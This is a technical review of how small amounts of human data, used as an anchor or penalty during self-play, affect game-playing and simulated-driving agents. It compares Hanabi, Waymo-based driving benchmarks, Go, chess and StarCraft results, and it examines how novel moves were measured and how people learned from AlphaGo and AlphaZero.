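Off-belief learning did well with the proxies but very badly with the bot, even though the proxies and the bot follow the same community's conventions. The bot probably interprets every hint by convention and plays the wrong card when its partner meant something else. The proxies are neural networks that had to learn to recover from bad situations, so they may cope better with such hints. Real players could fall anywhere between the two. An agent can therefore score well in the challenge without knowing the conventions its players use. The results of Fable's program also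 suggest this, since reading the conventions raised its score by more than 5 points with the bot but not at all with the proxies.

Anchoring to Astra's written program also restored the finesse. In three-player games, self-play agents never completed one, while agents anchored to the program did so in 45 percent of the situations that allowed it, close to the bot's 48 percent. With five players, however, the anchored agent scored 20.03 with the bot, below the 20.91 scored by Astra's program alone. Self-play can therefore still pull an agent away from conventions it would have done better to keep.

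This approach needs a capable model and a community that has written down its conventions. An older model, GPT-5.5, wrote worse programs after reading the conventions, and its score with the proxies fell from 13.68 to 8.88. The models had also learned about Hanabi from human writing before the experiment, and four of them could recall 83 to 89 percent of the H-Group material. Human knowledge still enters the training, but as text instead of a hundred thousand recorded games. Chirra and colleagues tested the agents only with other programs, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that the agents coordinate effectively with people in real-world settings.

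## Simulated driving: how much human data an anchor needs

Each driver has a private destination and gains nothing when others reach theirs, but a collision hurts everyone involved. Driving is therefore neither a contest, like StarCraft, nor a team game, like Hanabi. To avoid collisions, drivers depend on shared conventions, such as which side of the road to use, who goes first at a junction and how much room to leave.

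Self-play agents rewarded only for arriving safely learn to drive, but they settle on their own conventions about more than which side of the road to use. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that these agents may drive closer together than human reaction times would allow, because every other car is a copy of themselves. Training also discounts later rewards, so an agent gains by arriving as early as it can, while most people are content to arrive on time.

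Most driving simulators represent traffic as rectangles on a map and give each agent the positions and speeds of nearby cars. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to images, but the anchoring studies all use the simpler input, so they test decisions rather than perception.

### An anchor from half an hour of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky called their method human-regularized PPO. They took 200 nine-second scenes from a dataset recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo and cloned only the driving of the car that carried the sensors, which came to 30 minutes of data. The agents then trained by self-play in the same 200 scenes, controlling every vehicle. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the recorded driver's final position and nothing otherwise, and a crash removed it from the scene. The anchor strength was 0.06, on a scale where 1 would mean pure imitation.

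The researchers tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, a single policy controlled every car. In the other, it controlled one car while the rest repeated their recorded movements.

| Agent | Reached goal, with copies | Collided, with copies | Reached goal, in replayed traffic | Collided, in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
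| Self-play with anchor | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The anchor made a modest difference when agents drove among copies of themselves, but it almost halved collisions with replayed human drivers. Most cars in the dataset never cross another car's path, so the averages understate the effect. In the training scenes, the unanchored agent collided in 40 to 65 percent of cases where paths crossed, while the anchored agent's collision rate stayed within about 8 percentage points of its rate among copies.

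Even so, the anchored agent collided with replayed traffic in one out of seven tests, at least as often as the clone. The paper's headline figures, a 93 percent success rate and a 3 percent collision rate, come from the training scenes, with copies of the agent driving every car.

### A stronger model as the anchor

Chang and colleagues suspected that a better anchor would make agents more realistic. For SPACeR, they replaced the small clone with a traffic model trained on the full Waymo training set. The model sees the whole scene, but each agent sees only what is within 50 meters. Both choose from the same 200 short movements, which makes the penalty easy to compute.

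The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures realism by having a model simulate each scene 32 times and estimating how probable the real drivers' speeds, distances and road positions are, given those simulations. After a billion training steps, self-play without an anchor scored 0.710, self-play anchored to a small clone 0.716, and SPACeR 0.741. CAT-K, the kind of imitation model that served as SPACeR's anchor, scored 0.766, but SPACeR's network was one-fiftieth the size and simulated about nine times as many scenes per second.

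The quality of the anchor mattered little. A much weaker reference model, which scored only 0.636, still produced an agent that scored 0.732. Most of the benefit came from the KL penalty. Once it was in place, rewarding the agent for actions to which the reference model assigned high probability did not measurably improve the score, and the researchers could even remove the reward for reaching the goal.

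### Nine reward terms and no human driving

By contrast, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used no human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their agents drove 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The reward had nine terms. Agents gained points for reaching waypoints, moving forward and keeping to their lane, and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line on red and taking too long. Most of the weights varied at random from agent to agent, so the traffic included both cautious and reckless drivers.

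This reward specifies much of what an anchor would otherwise supply, although the researchers call it minimalistic. Designing it also took care. For example, they kept simulated red lights to ten seconds or less because agents that discount future rewards might learn to run longer ones.

A single GIGAFLOW policy beat the best specialized programs on three driving benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, and the researchers judged five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault. But the other vehicles in that test followed distance-keeping rules and had no human drivers. In a separate test, where all the traffic was cautious copies of the policy, it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents.

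GIGAFLOW's realism score was 0.62 under the benchmark's 2023 rules, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving and 0.50 for a policy that never moved. It beat several models trained on human data, but its speeds were less human-like than any of theirs. Its tuned reward produced safe driving but did not fully correct the agents' speeds.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with smaller networks and far less simulated driving. Their agents scored 17 to 30 out of 100 on three sets of routes where GIGAFLOW scored 92 to 99. The better of their two designs hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. Many of that design's other failures involved traffic rules.

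At stop signs, for instance, it stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. The designers had not penalized running stop signs, because their map did not distinguish them from yield signs. At some red lights, it swung into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which covered only its own side of the road. An anchor would probably discourage that detour without the designer having to foresee it, because people hardly ever drive that way.

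*TerraZero* (2026), which also trains agents without demonstrations, criticizes human-regularized PPO for tying behavior to the recorded driving and keeping self-play from exploring freely beyond it. It also considers SPACeR's separate reference model a drawback, though the trained agent drives without that model.

### From ten minutes of driving to thirty hours

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, measured how the amount of human driving data affects an anchored agent. The researchers, who call their method spiced self-play, cloned the sensor car's human driver from 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 scenes (10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving). They used each clone as an anchor by penalizing KL(anchor‖policy), with λ fixed at 0.075. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for a collision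 or for leaving the road.

Each agent trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then tested each agent on 10,000 scenes of replayed human traffic that it had not seen. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the agent was moving toward a vehicle in front of it, which excludes cases where another car hit the agent from behind.

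The comparison model was SMART, a traffic model trained by imitation. SMART learned from every vehicle in its training scenes, so it had more examples than the clones did from the same number of scenes. In the table, a safe trip means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving data | Clone alone: safe trips | Self-play anchored to the clone: at-fault collisions | SMART: at-fault collisions |
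|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 24% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 54% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 67% | similar | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | – | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the at-fault collision rate from 2.1 to 0.7 percent, and more data lowered it only to 0.6 percent. Across 10,000 test scenes, the first drop is far too large to come from the choice of scenes, but the second could easily be chance. The published settings list only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

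Half an hour of driving contains about 18,000 decisions, fewer than there were in the thousand Hanabi games that proved too little data to beat off-belief learning. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's driving game, the human data probably only has to identify a convention, not teach the agent to drive, and even a clone that drives badly can identify one.

The 30 minutes of human driving also don't include the recorded data used to set up the training scenes. The agents trained in up to 50,000 Waymo scenes, drawn from about 125 hours of recorded traffic, which supplied the roads and each car's starting position, starting speed and destination. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only ten scenes, the anchored agent's at-fault collision rate in human traffic was 14 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for 50,000 scenes. A small amount of human driving is therefore enough only if the agent can practice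 in many different places. The paper's figure of 2,500 times less human data than imitation is based only on the demonstrations, though maps and starting positions are probably cheaper to collect.

### Realism and the severity of collisions

Anchoring to 30 minutes of human driving raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, which is three-fifths of the way to SMART's 0.755. More data did not raise it further. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest the quality of the clone limits the score. SPACeR's results count against that explanation, because its agents scored about 0.73 with both weak and strong anchors.

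The benchmark may account for part of the limit. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while their agent legally drove straight on and got a low score for its position on the map. When sensor errors make recorded cars appear to collide or leave the road, the benchmark gives higher scores to agents that do the same. GIGAFLOW's score rose by two points out of a hundred when its developers added random noise to the cars' positions.

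The anchored agent's collisions were also less violent. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision changed the agent's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. Serious injury becomes much more likely when the change exceeds 15 miles per hour, which happened in 23.3 percent of the unanchored agent's collisions and 2.0 percent of the anchored agent's. That is about 50 severe collisions per 10,000 scenes without an anchor and one with it. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 meters per second (about 33 to 17 miles per hour).

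The published average collision speeds, 2.10 meters per second without an anchor and 1.78 with one, make the improvement look smaller. But the first average is inconsistent with the breakdown of collisions by speed. If 23.3 percent of collisions exceeded 15 miles per hour and 61.6 percent exceeded 5, the average must be at least 2.4 meters per second. Either the average or the breakdown is wrong, so the exact reduction in severe collisions is uncertain.

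### What the anchor costs

The anchored agent took an average of 64 steps per trip, compared with 38 for the unanchored one. Each step lasts a tenth of a second. The agent's objective discounts future rewards by 1 percent per step, so a reward at step 64 is worth 23 percent less than one at step 38.

Anchoring mostly improves the agent's driving for people sharing the road. The unanchored agent was on average 13.3 meters ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route, and anchoring reduced this gap to 5.6 meters. The anchored agent also kept a greater distance from other cars, cut in less and yielded at intersections. It probably still hurries, since its goal is to reach the driver's last recorded position and a full recording lasts 90 steps.

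In human traffic, anchored agents left the road in 1.1 to 1.4 percent of scenes, compared with 0.6 percent for the unanchored agent. This increase offsets up to half of the reduction in at-fault collisions, although crossing a road edge is often less serious than hitting a car. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had also found that a stronger anchor led to more off-road driving, which they attributed to the clone's bad actions.

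Some of these events may be errors in the data. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human driver's movements in the simulator, rounding each to the nearest available action, the car left the road in 1.2 percent of scenes. An agent that imitates people well in this simulator could leave the road about as often as the anchored agents did.

With only 10 minutes of data, the anchored agent also scored lower than the unanchored one when it drove among copies of itself. The clone trained on those 10 minutes completed fewer than one trip in four safely, so a penalty for departing from it could plausibly worsen the driving of an agent that would otherwise drive well.

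### What replayed traffic can show

No real person took part in any of these tests. Replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. If an agent arrives early at a junction, a real driver might brake, but a replayed one drives into the agent. Replayed traffic also leaves gaps where the recorded driver was, so an agent that copies that driver's path and speed will tend to stay safe without coordinating with anyone. This gives anchored agents an advantage.

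Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents against replayed traffic, with no self-play. These agents had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes with replayed traffic, a lower rate than any anchored self-play agent. When copies of them controlled all the cars, the rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2 percent. A low collision rate in replayed traffic is therefore weak evidence that an agent can deal with drivers who respond to it.

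A more informative test used the 200 scenes in which the sensor car's path crossed the most other paths. The researchers ran each scene ten times with replayed drivers and ten times with simulated drivers that follow simple rules and slow down for a car ahead. All the agents below had trained in 50,000 scenes.

| Anchor data | At-fault collisions, replayed drivers | Safe trips, replayed drivers | At-fault collisions, reactive drivers | Safe trips, reactive drivers |
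|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 90.8% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 92.3% | 3.1% | 88.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 93.1% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 93.5% | 3.6% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 94.9% | 2.2% | 90.8% |

When the other drivers reacted, the 30-minute anchor made no difference to the share of safe trips. It may have reduced at-fault collisions, but the standard errors are about 0.4 points and were calculated as if ten runs of the same scene were independent. Only the 30-hour anchor clearly reduced these collisions. The amount of human data an anchor needs may therefore depend on whether the other drivers react. The reacting drivers were rule-based, not human, so the test cannot establish how well any of these agents would drive among people.

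In the difficult scenes, the anchored agents also lose most of their lead over imitation in avoiding at-fault collisions. When trained on 52 days of driving, SMART had at-fault collisions in 2.7 percent of runs with replayed drivers, about the same as the agents with 30-minute and 3-hour anchors. The paper nevertheless states that anchored agents keep the same lead over SMART in these scenes. SMART did complete far fewer trips safely.

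Traffic that reacts can also change the ranking of driving programs. Chang and colleagues scored 38 programs in traffic controlled by SPACeR, in traffic controlled by CAT-K and among replayed drivers. The SPACeR scores agreed less with the replay scores than the CAT-K scores did. They interpret this as a sign that SPACeR's drivers react more realistically, but unrealistic reactions could also have lowered the agreement.

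### Better than its anchor

The 30-minute clone completed only 37 percent of trips safely in ordinary replayed traffic, while the agent anchored to it completed 93 percent in the difficult scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not fully understand how training corrects the clone's mistakes, or how bad a clone can be before it stops helping.

One plausible explanation is that the reward overrides the clone when following it would cause an accident. As with piKL3's weak anchor in Hanabi, the clone would then mainly affect choices between actions of nearly equal value, such as how fast to drive and how closely to follow. No experiment has separated these effects.

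If the benefit comes mainly from speed and distance, a designer might get much of it without human driving data. The unanchored agent could travel at up to 35 meters per second (126 kilometers per hour), and its reward encouraged it to drive fast. The study compared spiced self-play with an agent trained on the same bare reward. Comparing it with an agent trained in the same simulator on a tuned reward like GIGAFLOW's would show more clearly what the half hour of human driving contributed.

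## What each system gave up in strength and in novelty

An anchor holds an agent close to human play, so it is natural to expect the agent to lose some strength and some novelty. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The best play lies outside human play.
2. The penalty for departing from human play keeps the agent from reaching it.
3. Reaching it would help in the setting where people use the agent.

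Anchoring sacrifices little in any setting where at least one of these three assumptions is false. They are most plausible for a program built to win at Go, and at least one is doubtful in most other settings.

### How far the best play lies from human play

The best play in Go clearly includes moves that people had not played. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. A few months earlier, Master had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", a remark that *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes to illustrate the limits of human creativity.

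Ke's verdict was too harsh. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40 percent of professional moves since 1950 were the move KataGo ranked best. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games, its choices matched the players' more often as the games became more recent. Human play was apparently moving toward the machine's choices before players had such a machine to learn from.

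Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, argues that self-taught programs also arrived at the families of openings people had already settled on. The evidence for Go is indirect, because Beheim studied only games between people and inferred the programs' preferences from how little human openings changed. In chess, AlphaZero came to prefer the first moves people usually play, in roughly the same proportions.

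AlphaStar's results don't settle the question for StarCraft II, because the best professionals were still stronger. In Hanabi, the answer depends on the partner. Two copies of an agent score highest using private codes that no person uses, but those codes are useless with an unfamiliar partner. An agent that predicted human moves poorly was still one of the better partners for the human proxies, so the best play with human-like partners is not simple imitation.

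### What the penalty rules out

This argument does not apply to Overcooked, because Carroll's group used human data to train the agent's partner and did not penalize the agent for playing unlike people.

AlphaGo played the most famous novel move in Go, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. It estimated that a person would choose that move only once in 10,000 times. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaGo's tree search used a policy learned from human games as its prior, so a human prior does not prevent such a move if the program searches enough.

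In the search formula given earlier, a move's bonus depends on its human probability. Suppose people play one move half the time and another once in 10,000 times, and both look equally good so far. The search will try the common move about 5,000 times before it first tries the rare one, whatever the exploration constant.

The anchored Go and chess agents of Jacob and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move, so they would normally never try a move less than a fiftieth as likely as the leading one under the human-imitation policy. They were therefore very unlikely to find a move as unusual as AlphaGo's move 37, however good it was.

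Those experiments also give a rough estimate of how much strength is lost with a tighter anchor, at least against the clone. Loosening the anchor from c = 2 to c = 0.5 reduced the share of human moves matched by 1.4 percentage points in Go and 1.9 in chess, but made the agent about 230 Elo points stronger against the clone in Go and 145 in chess.

An agent can give up much less when a penalty is applied during training. When Chirra's group anchored Hanabi self-play to a program written by GPT-6 Astra, the agent's self-play score fell by only 0.2 points. In AlphaStar's ablation, the penalty made the agent stronger. A weak anchor still lets the agent choose an unusual move if it is much better than the usual one.

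### Where better play would help

A Go program built to win should play the strongest moves it can find, but that is the wrong aim for a chess program built as a practice partner. Allie without search, for example, was far too strong for beginners when it always played its most probable move. In StarCraft II, an unfamiliar strategy can be an advantage because the opponent has not prepared for it.

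Novelty is worth less when other people have to respond correctly, as in Hanabi and driving. A driver who merges in an unexpected way may cause an accident even if the merge would have been safe among copies of the same driver.

People may also want to learn from a program. Jacob and colleagues argue that self-taught programs play in an alien style that people find hard to understand and learn from. If so, an anchored program might be a better teacher even though it plays less well. Developments in Go after AlphaGo give some reason to doubt this.

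### The five settings compared

For each setting, the table uses the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of human data. The Overcooked figures are for GAMMA with and without human games. The Hanabi scores are for self-play with and without an anchor to Astra's program, which was based on written human conventions.

| Setting | Use of human data | Performance without it | Performance with it | Partner or opponent | Measured departure from human behavior | Not measured |
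|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Seeding (AlphaGo Master) | Elo 5,185 | Elo 4,858 | Other Go programs in the same tournament | Smaller self-play network matched 49.0% of professional moves; human-trained network matched 54.3% | Self-play with a human anchor, in either game |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | Seeding, anchor and strategies from replays | Elo 149 | Elo 1,540 | The same test agents | Final agents averaged 200–259 actions a minute; people averaged 234–317 | Longer training without human data; rarity of strategies |
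| Overcooked | Model of the partner | 81.1 and 88.3 points | 91.1 and 93.1 points | People, in two kitchens | None | How the agent's own play differed from people's |
| Hanabi | Anchor | 24.48 with itself; 11.64 with proxies | 24.28 with itself; 21.75 with proxies | As stated | In a separate test, agents predicted 32.7% of human moves without an anchor and 63.4% at λ = 0.2 | The same comparison with human partners |
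| Driving | Anchor from 30 minutes of data | 96.7% safe trips; 38 steps on average | 96.8% safe trips; 64 steps on average | Replayed human drivers, for safe trips | Distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver: 13.3 m without the anchor, 5.6 m with it | Human drivers who react; useful new maneuvers |

The Go comparison is the least controlled. AlphaGo Master also used handcrafted features and rollouts, so human games may not explain its 327-point deficit.

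AlphaStar's ablation figures measure only early progress, because those runs stopped after the equivalent of about two days of full-scale training. The final agents' ratings against people don't show what human data contributed over a full run, because DeepMind did not test a fully trained agent that had learned without it.

In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues cite an average score of 24.61 for SPARTA, a search method, in self-play. The anchored agent trained for piKL3 averaged about 23. The 1.6-point difference doesn't measure the strength lost to anchoring, because the two agents had different partners.

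SPARTA's players agree on a joint policy before the game, and the player who searches assumes the other will follow it. Hu and colleagues explain that if the partner departs from this policy even slightly, SPARTA may find no hand that fits what has happened. The anchored agent played with a weaker partner, the model of human players it had trained with. Neither score shows how well an agent would play with the other agent's partner.

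Anchoring slowed the driving agent but did not reduce its task success. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the anchor cut collisions of all kinds from 2.7 to 2.0 percent in replayed traffic, but the agent left the road more often. These changes nearly canceled out, so the share of safe trips stayed the same. The average trip took 68 percent longer.

### Three measures of novelty

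The performance figures do not measure novelty, which researchers have assessed by asking how improbable a move is under a model of human play, whether experts recognize a strategy as new, and whether people later adopt it.

The easiest measure of novelty to calculate is the probability that a human would make the same move, such as AlphaGo's estimate of 1 in 10,000. But blunders and private codes are improbable too, so a low probability is evidence of novelty only if the move also works. The measure can also miss a new plan made up of ordinary actions. SCC's use of Vikings in StarCraft II may have been such a plan.

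Experts can recognize such a plan and explain why it is surprising. However, they usually know which player is the machine, and they often comment on games chosen for being interesting.

Adoption by human players is stronger evidence that a strategy is useful, but it takes years to observe and leaves out strategies that only a machine can execute. It is also hard to tell whether players would have found a strategy without the machine.

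### Go players after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations and estimated the chance of winning after its own best move and after the human move. The researchers scored the human move by subtracting the difference from 100, so a move that reduced the chance of winning by 2 percentage points scored 98.

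They defined a game's novel move as the first one that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the first ten had not, the tenth was the novel move.

Move quality had changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. It then rose markedly, and novel moves began to appear earlier in games. After adjustment for the player and the move number, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11.

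Before 2016, professionals' novel moves, which departed from known sequences, were on average 0.61 points worse than their ordinary moves. Afterwards, they were only 0.09 points worse.

This does not show that novelty caused most of the improvement. Each game has at most one novel move among the 60, so the extra improvement in novel moves adds less than 0.01 points to the overall average. But the "ordinary" moves include every move played after the novel one, when the sequence is already new, so the classification can't separate the benefits of new ideas from those of playing familiar ideas better. Shin and colleagues leave the question of causation open.

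They did test whether players had simply memorized KataGo's choices:

- Quality still rose after they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice.
- It rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of games had left all known sequences by move 21.
- It rose for replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line.
- Novel moves still came earlier after the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database and dated them just before AlphaGo's success.

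These tests make it unlikely that players memorized only whole openings or exact positions. They are weaker evidence against memorized corner sequences, which can appear in many different games. Beheim describes a 1916 game and a 2017 game that diverge at the fourth move but later contain the same sequence of five moves. A player could learn such a sequence from a program and use it in a new position. KataGo, the judge, may also give slightly higher scores to players who have studied with it or similar programs.

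*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) gives better evidence, from a natural experiment, that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, unlike players with access.

The changes in openings look modest in Beheim's longer history, which covers 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. It focuses on the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Rare openings reappeared, but no major new families formed. Players had experimented far more in the early 1930s.

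Players may have kept what they had learned even though the rate of change returned to normal. Beheim's measure compares each year with the one before, so a permanent switch to new openings would also appear as a brief spike. The absence of new families is better evidence that the change was limited. This absence is compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings, because a new tenth move can belong to a very old type of opening.

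In chess, the effect of self-taught programs is harder to detect. Bilalić and colleagues analyzed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that play had improved mostly steadily over four decades, and that neural-network engines had not yet significantly affected the best players. This may be because those players had already been studying with superhuman engines for about 20 years. They may also have changed style without playing measurably better. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that he had "become a very different player in terms of style" under AlphaZero's influence.

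### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The historical studies can't show which ideas came from a machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected. They called each pattern a concept. To find advanced concepts, they used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

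To check whether each concept could be taught, the researchers then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and tested that version on new examples. They required that this earlier version rarely agree with the final one on a concept's examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

To test novelty, Schut and colleagues compared how AlphaZero's network represented its own games and those of grandmasters. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games produced about 5 percent more independent patterns than human games. These comparisons cover only what appears in human games as AlphaZero represents them, so they may miss ideas that grandmasters know but seldom have a chance to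 play.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without verbal explanation, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
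| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. The breakdown implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the published figure is too small, but even with an error of 0.3 the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

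The cause of the gain is less certain because the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have shown how much of the gain came from the particular concepts.

The grandmasters' comments support the claim of novelty. They described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares farther to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The unfamiliar part is the combination of two familiar ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, for a long-term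 advantage.

These results suggest that people can learn from self-taught programs, even when the programs play in unfamiliar ways. But the study included only concepts that another network could learn from examples, and the people who were taught them were among the best chess players in the world. Other players might still learn more from a program that stayed closer to human play.

### Novelty in the anchored systems

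There is no comparable evidence from anchored programs. AlphaZero and KataGo both learned without human games. The nearest case is SCC's use of Vikings in StarCraft II, which some players copied after a professional match, but the evidence for this is a brief report by SCC's developers.

Move prediction offers some indirect evidence. In the Hanabi tests, the agent with λ = 0.2 was only 4 percentage points less accurate than the clone at predicting human moves. It therefore stayed close to human play in those situations, but the gap could come from better moves, new mistakes or both. The test also used positions from human games, so it would miss the agent's best strategies if they lead to positions that people rarely reach.

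Average behavior, such as how often the Hanabi proxies gave hints, reveals even less, because agents with different conventions can have the same averages. AlphaStar's slower pace doesn't show what strategies it used either, especially since its designers limited how fast it could act.

Vinyals and colleagues also charted the units built by AlphaStar's human clone, which imitates people, and by the final Protoss agent. This comparison is the closest they came to measuring how far the agent's strategies had moved from human ones, but it can't show whether the agent used those units in a new way.

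The driving measurements are more informative because they separate speed from path. Without an anchor, the agent was on average 13.3 meters ahead of or behind the recorded driver, but only 2.4 meters to one side. The anchor reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 meters. It therefore mostly removed a difference in timing, and videos show that the unanchored agent drove very fast. Much of the sideways difference came from swerving around replayed cars. Some of those swerves may have been skillful maneuvers beyond a human driver's ability, and others may have been needed only because the agent was driving too fast. The published measurements do not distinguish between the two.
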